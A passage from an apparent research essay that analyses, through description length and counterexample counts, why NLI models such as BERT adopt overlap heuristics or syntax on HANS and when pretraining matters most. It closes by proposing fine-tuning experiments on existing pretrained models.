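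Description length doesn't explain several results. It depends on the data and the model, not on how long training lasts, yet BERT-base improves on HANS until around epoch 10 with the same MNLI pairs. HANS accuracy also varies a lot with the random seed and the training program, even when the pretrained model and the data stay the same. Explaining these differences requires a theory of how training finds the best available rule, as well as a theory of what that rule is.

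Counting bits even predicts the wrong direction for the effect of adding easy pairs. With the number of counterexamples fixed, the exceptions take slightly more bits to encode when there are more full-overlap entailments, which should favour syntax. Removing half of the 2,158 entailments would reduce the saving from learning syntax from 1,190 bits to about 950. In practice, training on WANLI without MNLI and removing biased pairs from MNLI both raised HANS accuracy. Those changes affected many other pairs too, but counting bits may miss part of how the proportion of counterexamples affects training.

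### Where pretraining should make the most difference

The inequality is only a rough guide, but it implies that the benefit of pretraining depends on how many counterexamples the training set contains. With none, a model uses syntax only if pretraining has made it as easy to learn as overlap. With thousands, the advantage of syntax is so large that even a model without pretraining will learn it. Pretraining should matter most between these extremes, where there are enough counterexamples for a pretrained model to learn syntax but too few for a model without pretraining.

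The HANS results broadly follow this pattern. Pretrained and unpretrained models score about the same when the training data contains no high-overlap non-entailments. The unpretrained ESIM also does as well as BERT on the original HANS templates after training on 30,000 similar pairs. But the scores of pretrained and unpretrained models differ widely after training on ordinary MNLI, which has a few hundred counterexamples. No experiment tests the same models across this whole range of counterexample counts.

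A figure such as "pretraining accounts for 60% of the improvement" would therefore hold only for a training set with about as many counterexamples as MNLI. The same pretraining could look less important if the dataset had either more counterexamples or fewer.

Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning Warstadt and colleagues' 12 existing pretrained models on MNLI with none, some, all or several times its present number of counterexamples, then reporting accuracy on both halves of HANS. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) used description-length probing to measure how easily other linguistic features can be extracted from these models. Doing the same for who did what to whom would show whether ease of extraction predicts the number of counterexamples a model needs. The smallest models may be too weak at inference for their HANS scores to mean much, so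 comparing the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words would probably be most informative.
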